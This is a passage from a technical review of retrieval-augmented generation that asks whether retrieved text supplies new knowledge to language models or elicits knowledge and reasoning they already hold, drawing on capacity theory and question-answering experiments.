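# Retrieval augmentation: does search supply knowledge or elicit reasoning?

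## What retrieval augmentation is, and what supplying and eliciting mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for improving the answers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a query and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. *Synergizing RAG and Reasoning* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the usual reasons for adding retrieval: without it, a model's information is out of date and limited on specialist subjects, and its answers are prone to factual error.

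Models often score higher on tests when they are given documents, for two possible reasons. Retrieval may *supply* a fact, premise, method or answer that the model could not have produced itself, or it may *elicit* knowledge or reasoning that the model already had. If search mostly supplies, a forecast of what a model with search can do has to start from the text it can find, and keeping hazardous material out of both its training data and its search results could prevent it from completing a hazardous task. If search mostly elicits, a test without tools understates what the model can already do, and removing the documents protects much less.

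### Facts in the weights, text in the input

A language model is a stack of layers of arithmetic controlled by billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and a statement that recurs in the training text leaves a trace in them. Parametric knowledge, or memory, is whatever the model can state from its weights with no document in its input.

Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one word position at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarises probing and editing experiments that locate much factual storage in the feed-forward parts. These work roughly like lookup tables, with the internal pattern for a subject as the key and the associated information as the value. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced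 recall in GPT-2 and other models. Early and middle layers added many related attributes to the subject's representation, and attention at the last position then extracted the one needed to answer the question. Some of the subject–attribute links were in the attention weights, so the lookup table is only an approximation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found no single layer or range of layers responsible for a given fact, and found several separate routes by which a model could retrieve it.

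This makes it hard to tell whether a model has stored a fact by looking inside it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats the reliability of such inspection as an open question and tests for stored facts by asking the model instead. Most of the evidence about supply and elicitation is similarly indirect.

Text in the input changes no weights. It affects the model only through attention, as Su, Ai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and the effect ends when the text is removed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the mechanism as writing followed by reading. Suppose the input contains the words "Architect: Orsatti". A first set of attention heads (the small units that make up attention) tags each word with the word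 before it. When "Architect:" appears again, a second set finds the word with that tag, "Orsatti", and copies it. Statistics over the training text could not have provided this link, so this is supply in its most literal form. Other heads seem to pick out what is worth copying. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, *AttnComp* (2025) found heads in the middle layers that gave relevant evidence noticeably more attention than the rest of the text.

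### The steps of RAG, and where they came from

Two papers from 2020 set the pattern. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, started from a storage problem: a network holds facts only implicitly, and holding more of them takes an ever larger network. They trained a model together with a retriever that looked up Wikipedia passages. A few months later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, extended the idea to models that write free text, and gave RAG its name. Their system worked like this:

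1. Index. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a coordinate for its content.
2. Query. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same kind.
3. Retrieve. Software scored chunks by the inner product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and kept the best few, five or ten during training.
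4. Insert. The system joined each retrieved chunk to the question.
5. Generate. BART, a model with 400 million weights, produced an answer from the combined text.

In symbols, for a question $x$, an answer $y$ and retrieved chunks $z$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Each chunk contributes to the choice of answer, weighted by how relevant the retriever rated it. The conventional pipeline is now cruder. It appends the retrieved documents to the prompt and leaves the model to determine how to use them.

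Closed-book answering means answering without any supplied text, and open-book answering means answering with it. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' open-book system, RAG, scored 44.5%, against 36.6% for the best closed-book system, which had 11 billion weights. The two systems used different models, so the eight-point gap doesn't cleanly measure what retrieval adds. RAG also didn't copy all of its correct answers from the retrieved text. On questions where no retrieved chunk contained the answer, it still got 11.8% right, while a system that could only copy would have scored zero.

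The way Guu and colleagues trained their retriever shows how easily supply and elicitation run together. After each prediction, training adjusted the relevance score of document $z$ in proportion to

$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x),$$

which is positive exactly when the right answer $y$ is more probable with that document than it is on average across the retriever's choices. A document that states the fact earns the same reward as a document that merely jogs the model's memory, provided both raise the probability equally. Test accuracy has the same blind spot.

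### One retrieval or many

The 2020 systems retrieved text once, before the model wrote anything. Su and colleagues point out that this assumes all the relevant material can be gathered in advance, which fails when one answer determines the next question. Later systems retrieve during generation. In some, the model writes a special marker when it needs outside text. In others, a monitor tracks the probabilities of the generated words and triggers a search when they drop.

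A search agent is a model that issues its own queries over many steps and decides when to stop. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity as examples. This matters here because an agent's queries come from its own memory and reasoning. A model with a good guess at the answer can search to confirm it, while a model with no idea has to find the answer, and both may retrieve the same page.

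### Five things a rise in accuracy can consist of

The question "In which country did the architect of the Corvane Library grow up?" requires two facts, the architect's name and the country. The library and its architect, Lena Orsatti, are invented. A document could turn a wrong answer into a right one in five ways.

The retrieved text could contain a new fact. If Orsatti is a newcomer who finished the library last month, the weights hold nothing about her, and everything has to come from the text. In the best-known early demonstration, Lewis and colleagues swapped the Wikipedia index their system searched. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018 and asked who held each. With the matching year's Wikipedia, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong year's, it got 12% and 4% right. The text clearly determined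 the answer, but BART, the system's language model, may still have stored the other name, so events after the end of training make a cleaner test.

A retrieved document could prompt recall of a stored fact. Suppose a page reproduces Orsatti's biography but breaks off just before the name of the country. A model that failed the bare question might complete the sentence, because the words resemble the text it learned from. Lewis and colleagues saw something similar when their system wrote quiz clues about Hemingway. It relied on a retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its reliance on that passage dropped after the first word. BART without retrieval could finish the title when given only "The Sun". In this single but clear example, the model used the passage to select the title and completed it from memory.

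The page could provide a missing premise. It names Orsatti as the library's architect but contains nothing about her childhood. The model already has the fact that Orsatti grew up in Uruguay, and it can combine two facts, but without the page it could not connect the library to her.

The retrieved text could give the model a method for reaching the answer, which the model still has to carry out. Li and colleagues describe systems that retrieve lemmas from theorem libraries for a proof, or pseudocode for a programming task.

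It could also contain the finished answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades this problem by severity for agents that take public tests while connected to the web. The mildest case is a search result whose address reveals the name of the test. The next is the source passage used to write the question. The worst is a page with both the question and its official answer, which reduces the task to looking up a value. Guu and colleagues had found the same problem in training. When the retriever could fetch the document a sentence came from, training shifted it towards finding exact matches, so they excluded that document.

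The new fact and the finished answer are cases of supply, and prompted recall is a case of elicitation. The missing premise combines the two. The model fails without the page, and a model that has never stored where Orsatti grew up fails even with it. Because the answer needs both the page and the stored fact, there is no sensible way to credit 60% of it to the page and 40% to memory. Gao and colleagues likewise define each reasoning step as a function of the current state of the problem, parametric knowledge and retrieved knowledge. The value of a document therefore depends on the model that reads it, and a page that was useless to last year's model can complete the answer for this year's. Similarly, a method helps only a model that can carry it out.

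### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an experimenter has 100 two-step questions like the one about the library and runs the same model on them under three conditions. In the third, the experimenter gives the model oracle evidence, which means documents known to contain the information needed to answer. These figures are invented.

| Condition | Correct (invented) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
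| Closed-book | 20% | 70 points below oracle: missing text |
| The system's own retrieval | 50% | 40 points below oracle: retrieval |
| Oracle evidence | 90% | 10 points below perfect: reading |

Giving this model the right text raises its score by 70 points, the difference between closed-book and oracle. With actual retrieval, the gain is 30 points. The other 40 are the retrieval shortfall, because the same model does well when given the correct documents. The last 10 points are lost to errors in reading and reasoning (or to faulty questions), since the model had the evidence and still answered incorrectly.

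We can also estimate how often the search succeeded. If the model scores 90% when retrieval finds the evidence and 20% when it doesn't, an overall score of 50% means that $0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.5$, where $s$ is the share of searches that succeeded. So $s$ is about 43%. This optimistically assumes that a failed search does no harm.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like this in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. Doctoral students wrote questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025, and listed the concepts each solution required. Fourteen models averaged 55.9% with the question alone and 75.4% with the list of concepts. When given only the relevant documents instead, they averaged 62.9%, which fell to 51.2% when distracting documents on the same topic were mixed in. Twelve of the fourteen did worse with this mixture than with no documents. Some of that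 damage may be an artefact, because the experimenters cut long texts down to their beginning and end, which could have removed needed passages. But the cuts alone can't easily explain the gap between the concepts and the documents. Models given documents often ignored the procedure described in the text and used a familiar rule of thumb.

The closed-book score in that experiment is a reason to be cautious about the invented score. The question writers wanted questions that memory alone could not answer, so they kept a question only if an offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1, had failed it three times without the concepts. But the models they then tested answered more than half of the questions from memory and reasoning alone, so one model's failures had shown very little about what other models could do unaided.

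So the 70-point gap does not prove that the facts were absent from the weights. The weights may have contained both facts without the model connecting them, only one of the facts, or both in a form that the question did not elicit. Oracle evidence fixes all three problems, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

The further test is to ask the model for each fact separately, first who designed the library and then, in a fresh conversation, where Lena Orsatti grew up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the oracle documents rescued 70 questions. On 25 of those, the model answers both parts correctly when asked one at a time, so it had both facts but failed to combine them. On another 30 it gets one part right, which is the missing-premise case. On the remaining 15 it gets neither, which suggests that it never had those facts.

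A wrong answer to a plain question is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, at least for the sort of fact found in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the original passage up to just before the answer. By that measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering without a chain of thought. Part of the gap arises because storage required success on only one of two tasks, whereas recall required correct answers to four versions of the question, two of them in reverse. But even on forward questions alone, GPT-5 missed about 17% of the facts it had stored. Storage rates could be far lower for something like an obscure laboratory protocol, since developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training data.

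## What theory says retrieval can and cannot add

Theorists have tried two ways of working out how much a document can add. One group compared the number of facts that fit in a model's weights with the number the model can look up. This comparison sets no limit on the facts that retrieval can supply. Another group treated reasoning as a tree of calculations and asked how much of the tree a document can replace. In that analysis, retrieval plays only a small role in extending inference. Both approaches rely on simplifying assumptions that often don't hold for current systems.

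### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, treat a fact as three pieces of text: a name, an attribute and a value. For the invented architect of the Corvane Library, one fact would be (Lena Orsatti, childhood country, Uruguay). A model has learned a set of facts if it gives the right value for every pair of name and attribute. (The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has another title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.)

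Suppose there are $N$ facts, and each value is one of $V$ equally likely possibilities. There are $V^N$ ways to fill in all the values. A type of model that can learn any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each one. With $P$ weights of $b$ bits each, there are at most $2^{bP}$ settings, so

$$2^{bP} \ge V^N, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P \ge \frac{N \log_2 V}{b}.$$

The number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, however the model is trained. Patterns in the facts reduce the number of weights needed. For example, if everyone in a family shares a birthplace, there are fewer possible sets of facts to tell apart.

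Storing a billion facts with 1,024 possible values each takes 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, because each fact needs $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. If every bit of a 16-bit weight could store facts, 625 million weights would be enough, but trained models store far fewer than 16 bits of facts per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must contain to answer as accurately as it did. They found about 2 bits per weight when the training text had presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 presentations. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much shorter an encoding of the strings became with the trained model's help. Their estimate was about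 3.6 bits. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits. The figure clearly depends on the task and the training, and it moves the answer for a billion facts a good deal:

| Assumption | Bits per weight | Weights for a billion facts (calculated) |
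|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit weight stores facts | 16 | 0.6 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 2.8 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 5 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 10 billion |
| The same, with seven-eighths of the training text junk | 0.05 | 200 billion |

The last row is probably the most relevant to obscure facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity to store facts presented 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a label, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to a factor of two.

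Estimates for real bodies of knowledge vary just as widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They believe that the roughly 20 billion words in these sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion weights after 100 passes through the data. This estimate is probably too high, because recall in their experiments was still improving up to about 1,000 passes.

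The bound limits the total a model can store, so it gives little reason to expect a gap in any particular subject. A specialist field with 100,000 facts of 10 bits each contains a million bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing them takes 500,000 weights, or 0.007% of a model with 7 billion weights. If a large model doesn't know such a field, the more likely reason is that its training text rarely or never covered it.

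### An apparent exception to the bound

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the proportional rule. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly after training on each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width of the model (the length of its internal vectors) grew only with the logarithm of that number. For the largest set, the layer itself needed only 4,617 weights.

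But those 4,617 weights can't contain all the facts. Each of the 49,920 facts had 16,640 possible values, so storing them all takes about 700,000 bits. That is 152 bits for each weight in the layer, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The rest has to be in the embedding table, which here gives each entity its own starting vector. The table grew with the number of entities, and at the largest size it held 99% of all the weights. When Basareh and colleagues counted every weight, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight in the larger models, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

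They also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ weights are enough to store $N$ facts. By the counting argument, this can work only if the weights become more precise as $N$ grows. Storing a billion yes-or-no facts in about 32,000 weights would take about 32,000 bits per weight. Real hardware stores weights at a fixed precision, so in practice the number of weights must still grow in proportion to the number of facts.

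### A circuit for looking facts up

Houliston and colleagues' other theorem concerns a model that can query a database. They construct a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, that needs at most eight layers to answer questions about any number of names. Its size depends on how many attributes there are (at most as the square of that number) but not on how many names or values the database contains. Given "Where did Lena Orsatti grow up?", it would work roughly like this:

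1. Early layers compare the start of the question with the fixed opening phrase for each attribute, and mark the one that matches.
2. The model writes the command that belongs to that attribute, such as "FIND childhood country FOR".
3. Later layers work out where the name begins and ends. They measure the distance from the opening phrase to the question mark and subtract the known length of the closing words.
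4. The model copies the name into the command, one piece at a time.
5. The database returns "Uruguay", and the model copies this into a fixed answer template.

The weights contain the wording of questions and commands but nothing about Orsatti. If the database listed Norway instead, the model would answer "Norway", so retrieval supplies the fact here and elicits none from the weights.

To test the theory, Houliston and colleagues trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, on invented biographies. Each person had a birthplace (7 possibilities), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). For each number of facts, they found the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of them.

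Models that had to memorise the facts needed about eight more weights for each additional fact. An average fact in this set contains 7.8 bits, so the models stored just under one bit per extra weight, towards the low end of the published estimates. For small sets, the number of weights needed grew more slowly than the number of facts, which the theorem doesn't explain.

Small models with the database needed more weights as the number of facts grew to about 1,000, but hardly any more after that. Houliston and colleagues also tested these models on databases of new facts. Those trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a model that always gives the same answer, because they had memorised their training examples despite having a lookup tool. Those trained on more facts learned a general procedure for writing queries and could use it with unfamiliar names.

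Existing language models needed much less training. Houliston and colleagues took models with 135 million to 8 billion weights and trained them further on 500 to 50,000 invented facts. The models learned to use the database in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts it contained. This suggests they already had most of the skill, so a little training elicited it and the database supplied the facts.

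Memorising the same facts took longer and lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The smaller models lost the most. Houliston and colleagues blame both limited capacity and interference from the new training, but the first looks doubtful. Fifty thousand of these facts take up about 390,000 bits, or 0.14% of what the smallest model could hold at 2 bits per weight. It seems more likely that narrow, repetitive training disrupted existing skills.

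### Reasoning as a tree

An answer can require reasoning as well as facts. *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2024) starts from the fact that a model has a fixed number of layers. A calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, which limits how many dependent steps the model can complete in a single pass.

They draw the steps as a tree. Each node is a calculation that passes its result upwards, and the root is the answer. A document that contains a node's result can replace that node, and any calculation needed only for that result becomes unnecessary. One of their examples is the question of who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. A page about the programme can replace the node that works out what *General Hospital* is.

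Suppose a question compares two quantities. Each quantity depends on two intermediate results, and each intermediate result depends on two basic facts. These dependencies form a tree with 15 nodes on four levels: eight facts, four intermediate results, two quantities and one comparison.

Suppose a document states the first quantity. The model no longer needs that quantity's two intermediate results and four basic facts, so six nodes disappear, and it reads a seventh from the page. This removes nearly half the work. But the model still has to get from basic facts to the second quantity and then make the comparison, which takes four levels as before, so a model that couldn't handle four levels still can't. The depth falls to three if documents also supply the two intermediate results behind the second quantity, and to two only if they supply the second quantity itself.

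The cut is this clean because each node in the example feeds exactly one other. Liu and colleagues allow a result to feed several nodes above it, and it becomes unnecessary only when documents have removed the need for it in all of them. Let $t$ be the share of nodes already removed from the layer above, $n$ the number of nodes in that layer, $p$ the chance that a document supplies a given result, and $q$ the chance that any particular link between two nodes is absent. The expected share removed from the next layer down is then

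$$f(t) = p + (1-p)\,q^n\left(q^{-nt} - 1 + t\right).$$

The first term is what documents supply directly, and the rest is the indirect effect. The share removed settles at about 51.5% when the layer above has nine nodes, each link has a 55% chance of existing, and documents supply half of all results. The indirect effect adds only 1.5 percentage points because a typical result feeds about five nodes, and documents rarely remove all five. Documents would have to supply about 86% of the results in each layer to remove everything below.

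Reasoning depth falls only when every node in a layer is removed. If a layer has nine nodes, each with an independent 51.5% chance of removal, all nine disappear about once in 400 cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that documents can usually let a model skip only the lowest layers, because most retrieved pages explain basic concepts. The exception is a page that happens to contain something close to the final answer.

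### The cost of reading

Reading also uses layers. Liu and colleagues assume that extracting a result from a document takes a fraction $\lambda$ of the layers the model would need to calculate it. In the 15-node tree, each quantity is on the third level, so calculating it would take three layers. If $\lambda$ is one half, reading both quantities takes 1.5 layers and comparing them takes one more, so the model needs 2.5 layers instead of four.

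They then add $t_f$ layers for separating relevant text from irrelevant text. Reading saves depth only if

$$\lambda l + t_f < l, \qquad\text{or}\qquad l > \frac{t_f}{1-\lambda},$$

where $l$ is the level of the node. With two layers of filtering, reading a quantity takes 3.5 layers and calculating it takes three. The break-even level is four, the top of the tree, so even a document with the final answer would save no depth.

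Liu and colleagues argue that filtering is hard because relevance can depend on three words at once, while attention compares words in pairs. Suppose the text describes Alice as exhausted and Bob as excited, and the question is how Bob feels. To discard "exhausted", the model has to connect it with Alice and notice that the question is about Bob. They prove that a single attention layer can't do this in general unless it is large enough relative to the length of the text. For several layers, their argument relies on an unproved conjecture.

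They also don't measure $\lambda$ or $t_f$ in any real model. Their experiments found that distracting documents lowered scores on factual questions in most cases, but didn't vary the depth of reasoning. The tree therefore plausibly explains why documents help inference less than they help recall, but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much less.

### Where the assumptions fail

Houliston and colleagues assume that the question names the entity and the attribute in a fixed form, and that the database always returns the correct value. The two-step question about the architect of the Corvane Library breaks the first assumption because it doesn't name Orsatti. The circuit could look up the architect's name, or the country where Orsatti grew up, if asked for either directly, but the theorem doesn't cover the inference needed to split the original question into those two lookups.

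A search engine also returns passages rather than values, and they may be irrelevant, incomplete or wrong. A larger collection contains more facts but also more pages that resemble the right one. The theorem shows that a model doesn't need more weights as the store grows, but not that the search will keep finding the right entry.

The tree argument has a different weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their depth limit applies to a single pass. A model that writes out a chain of thought adds each intermediate result to its input, so the next pass can start from there. With enough steps, it can work through a tree much deeper than its number of layers. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do this routinely.

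For these models, the number of steps may matter more than the depth. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each step right 95% of the time and that any mistake makes the answer wrong. It completes all 15 steps of the comparison correctly in 46% of attempts ($0.95^{15}$). If a document supplies the first quantity, nine steps remain, eight calculations and one reading, and the model succeeds in 63% of attempts ($0.95^9$). The document adds 17 percentage points without changing the depth of the tree.

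### What to expect from the experiments

The counting argument predicts no fixed limit on how much retrieval can improve answers to single-fact questions, as long as the search finds the right text. The gains should be largest for small models and for facts that training text rarely mentions. A large model may already store common facts, and retrieval could then raise its score by helping it recall them.

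The tree argument implies that, on questions that require inference, background pages should help modestly and pages that contain a result close to the answer should help much more. Irrelevant text could cancel the gain. The gain should also depend on the type of model. A model that has too few layers for a question and doesn't use a chain of thought benefits only if the documents shorten every branch that is too deep. A reasoning model can benefit from any correct intermediate result, because each one removes a chance to make a mistake.

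## Question-answering experiments that control what the model reads

Question-answering experiments can test whether retrieval helps most with small models and obscure facts, because the experimenter chooses the questions, varies the supplied text and compares each answer with the one the model gives without that text.

### Popular and obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a test called PopQA. They took 14,000 facts of 16 kinds, such as places of birth and film directors, from Wikidata and turned each into a question. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models, including two versions of GPT-3, answered the questions first without any retrieved text and then with one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

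Without retrieval, larger models outscored smaller ones mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 got only 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights that used retrieval outscored davinci-003 without it on these questions. For popular subjects, the retrieved paragraph helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

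Across all questions, retrieval raised davinci-003's score by 7 percentage points. It corrected the answers to 17% of the questions and spoiled the answers to 10%. Mallen and colleagues also recorded how often the paragraph contained a correct answer in each group, so we can calculate what the model did with useful and useless paragraphs:

| davinci-003's closed-book answer | Correct with a paragraph containing the answer | Correct with a paragraph lacking it |
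|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 32% |
| Wrong | 74% | 4% |

When the model couldn't answer a question from memory, it usually succeeded if the paragraph it was given contained the answer and almost always failed otherwise, as expected if retrieval supplies knowledge. But when the paragraph lacked the answer, the model also got about two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly from memory wrong. Bad retrieval reduces accuracy more on popular subjects because the model answers more of those questions correctly from memory.

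Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. Their best system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. It combined retrieval with background passages that the model wrote itself. Those passages contained nothing from outside the model's weights, so any gain from them came from elicitation.

A subject's popularity still affects how much some newer models can recall about it. In *RPDR* (2026), the strongest of four models correctly answered 22.7% of PopQA's rarest questions from memory and 50.3% of its most common ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of reference facts a model produced, for 600 entities in three popularity groups. GPT-5.4's recall was 0.34 for the two less popular groups and 0.47 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 0.09 for all three.

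Search engines have trouble with rare subjects too. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that vector-based retrievers systematically miss some entities, so adding retrieval alone does not close the gap for obscure facts. Search may be most likely to fail on the questions where the model most needs outside text.

When search works, it can raise accuracy by much more than GPT-3's 7 points. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their developers' own web search. Search raised average accuracy from 30.8% to 87.7% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 56.4% to 72.6% on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time. In a separate SimpleQA test that varied the number of search results, accuracy levelled off at about six to ten results. SimpleQA is public, so some of the gain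 on it could come from web pages that reproduce the test.

### When text is sufficient

A page can be relevant to a question without helping to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what a 404 error means is on topic but doesn't name the laboratory.

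*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction formally. A question $Q$ and a text $C$ have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can check the text before the model answers. Text can also be sufficient but wrong under this definition. For example, a page wrongly stating that Lena Orsatti grew up in Norway would be sufficient for a question about where she grew up.

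The text must also contain every step of the argument, so a page that supplies only a missing premise, such as the name of the Corvane Library's architect, counts as insufficient context.

People labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, while checking only whether the text contained the correct answer matched 81%. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label FreshQA and two tests that often require linking several facts, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. People had chosen FreshQA's source pages, and 77% of its questions had sufficient context. Only 45% of MuSiQue's questions did, although that test comes with its own texts.

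The four models they tested gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient / insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient / insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient / insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

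The three larger models failed on 11% to 33% of questions even when given sufficient text. Some of these failures came from errors in the tests, where the official answer contradicted the source. In others, the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly or got the arithmetic wrong. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

Gemma did nearly as well as the larger models on HotpotQA but far worse than them on the other two tests. Joren and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's shorter retrieved texts. If they are right, Gemma struggles mainly with long texts.

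### Wrong answers instead of abstentions

A model with insufficient text and no relevant memory should decline to answer. The larger models often guessed instead. On the 52 pairs that people labelled insufficient, Gemini gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 15%. With sufficient text, Claude was wrong only 3% of the time. These samples are small, but the change for Claude is too large to be noise.

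Adding text made models less likely to abstain. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text makes a model more confident, although they did not test this explanation. Grading may also contribute, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing.

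This change in willingness to answer makes it harder to measure what retrieval supplies. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero closed-book because it abstained from every question, perhaps because the answers change with time. But when it received text that did not contain the answer, it got 41.2% of those questions right. Some of these answers may have relied on partial information in the text or on lucky guesses. Many probably came from memory, with the text only prompting the model to attempt an answer, so a closed-book score can understate what a model knows when it declines to guess.

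Joren and colleagues tried to teach the small model Mistral to abstain by training it on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The model instead abstained less often, falling from 11.8% of test questions before training to about 2% or fewer afterwards. The same training without the replacements removed abstentions altogether, so the replacements had only partly offset a general push towards answering. A separate filter that combined the model's stated confidence with the sufficiency label worked better, raising accuracy on answered questions by up to 10%.

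Later studies found the same problem in newer models. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on texts altered to make them unusable in specific ways. Even frontier models refused correctly less than half the time on tasks with several documents, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning helped. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of cases with insufficient evidence.

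More caution would only partly solve the problem, because models also abstain when the evidence is sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions with sufficient evidence, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 21.3%. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising given the definition of sufficiency, since a misleading passage can contain a plausible answer.

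### Correct answers from insufficient text

The larger models answered a third to three-fifths of questions correctly when the text was insufficient (see table). Labelling errors explain only a small part of this. Of the human-labelled pairs that Gemini rated insufficient, about 8% were actually sufficient (calculated from its accuracy figures).

Joren and colleagues think memory is the main explanation, because the models could answer many of these questions closed-book. But some correct answers remained after they removed those questions, and they found several causes. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess would often succeed. In other cases, the text resolved an ambiguity or supplied part of the chain of facts needed for the answer.

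One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model could take a name from the page and the role from memory, so this is a real example of a missing premise. A model with search may therefore still answer correctly after every page that states the answer is removed.

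### Small models with the answer in front of them

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found that small models often could not read supplied text well enough to gain from it. Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion weights on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The conditions were no text, passages found by matching words, passages found by comparing vectors, and an oracle passage that contained the correct answer. The 8-billion model was tested only in a smaller version of the experiment, without the oracle.

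Pandey first ran each model closed-book and split the questions into those it knew and those it didn't. By construction, every model scores 100% on its known questions and 0% on its unknown ones without text. For the three mid-sized models, the percentages correct were:

| Weights | Share known | Unknown: vector search / oracle | Known: vector search / oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6 / 10.0 | 36.0 / 43.0 |
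| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2 / 12.8 | 46.4 / 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 58.4 |

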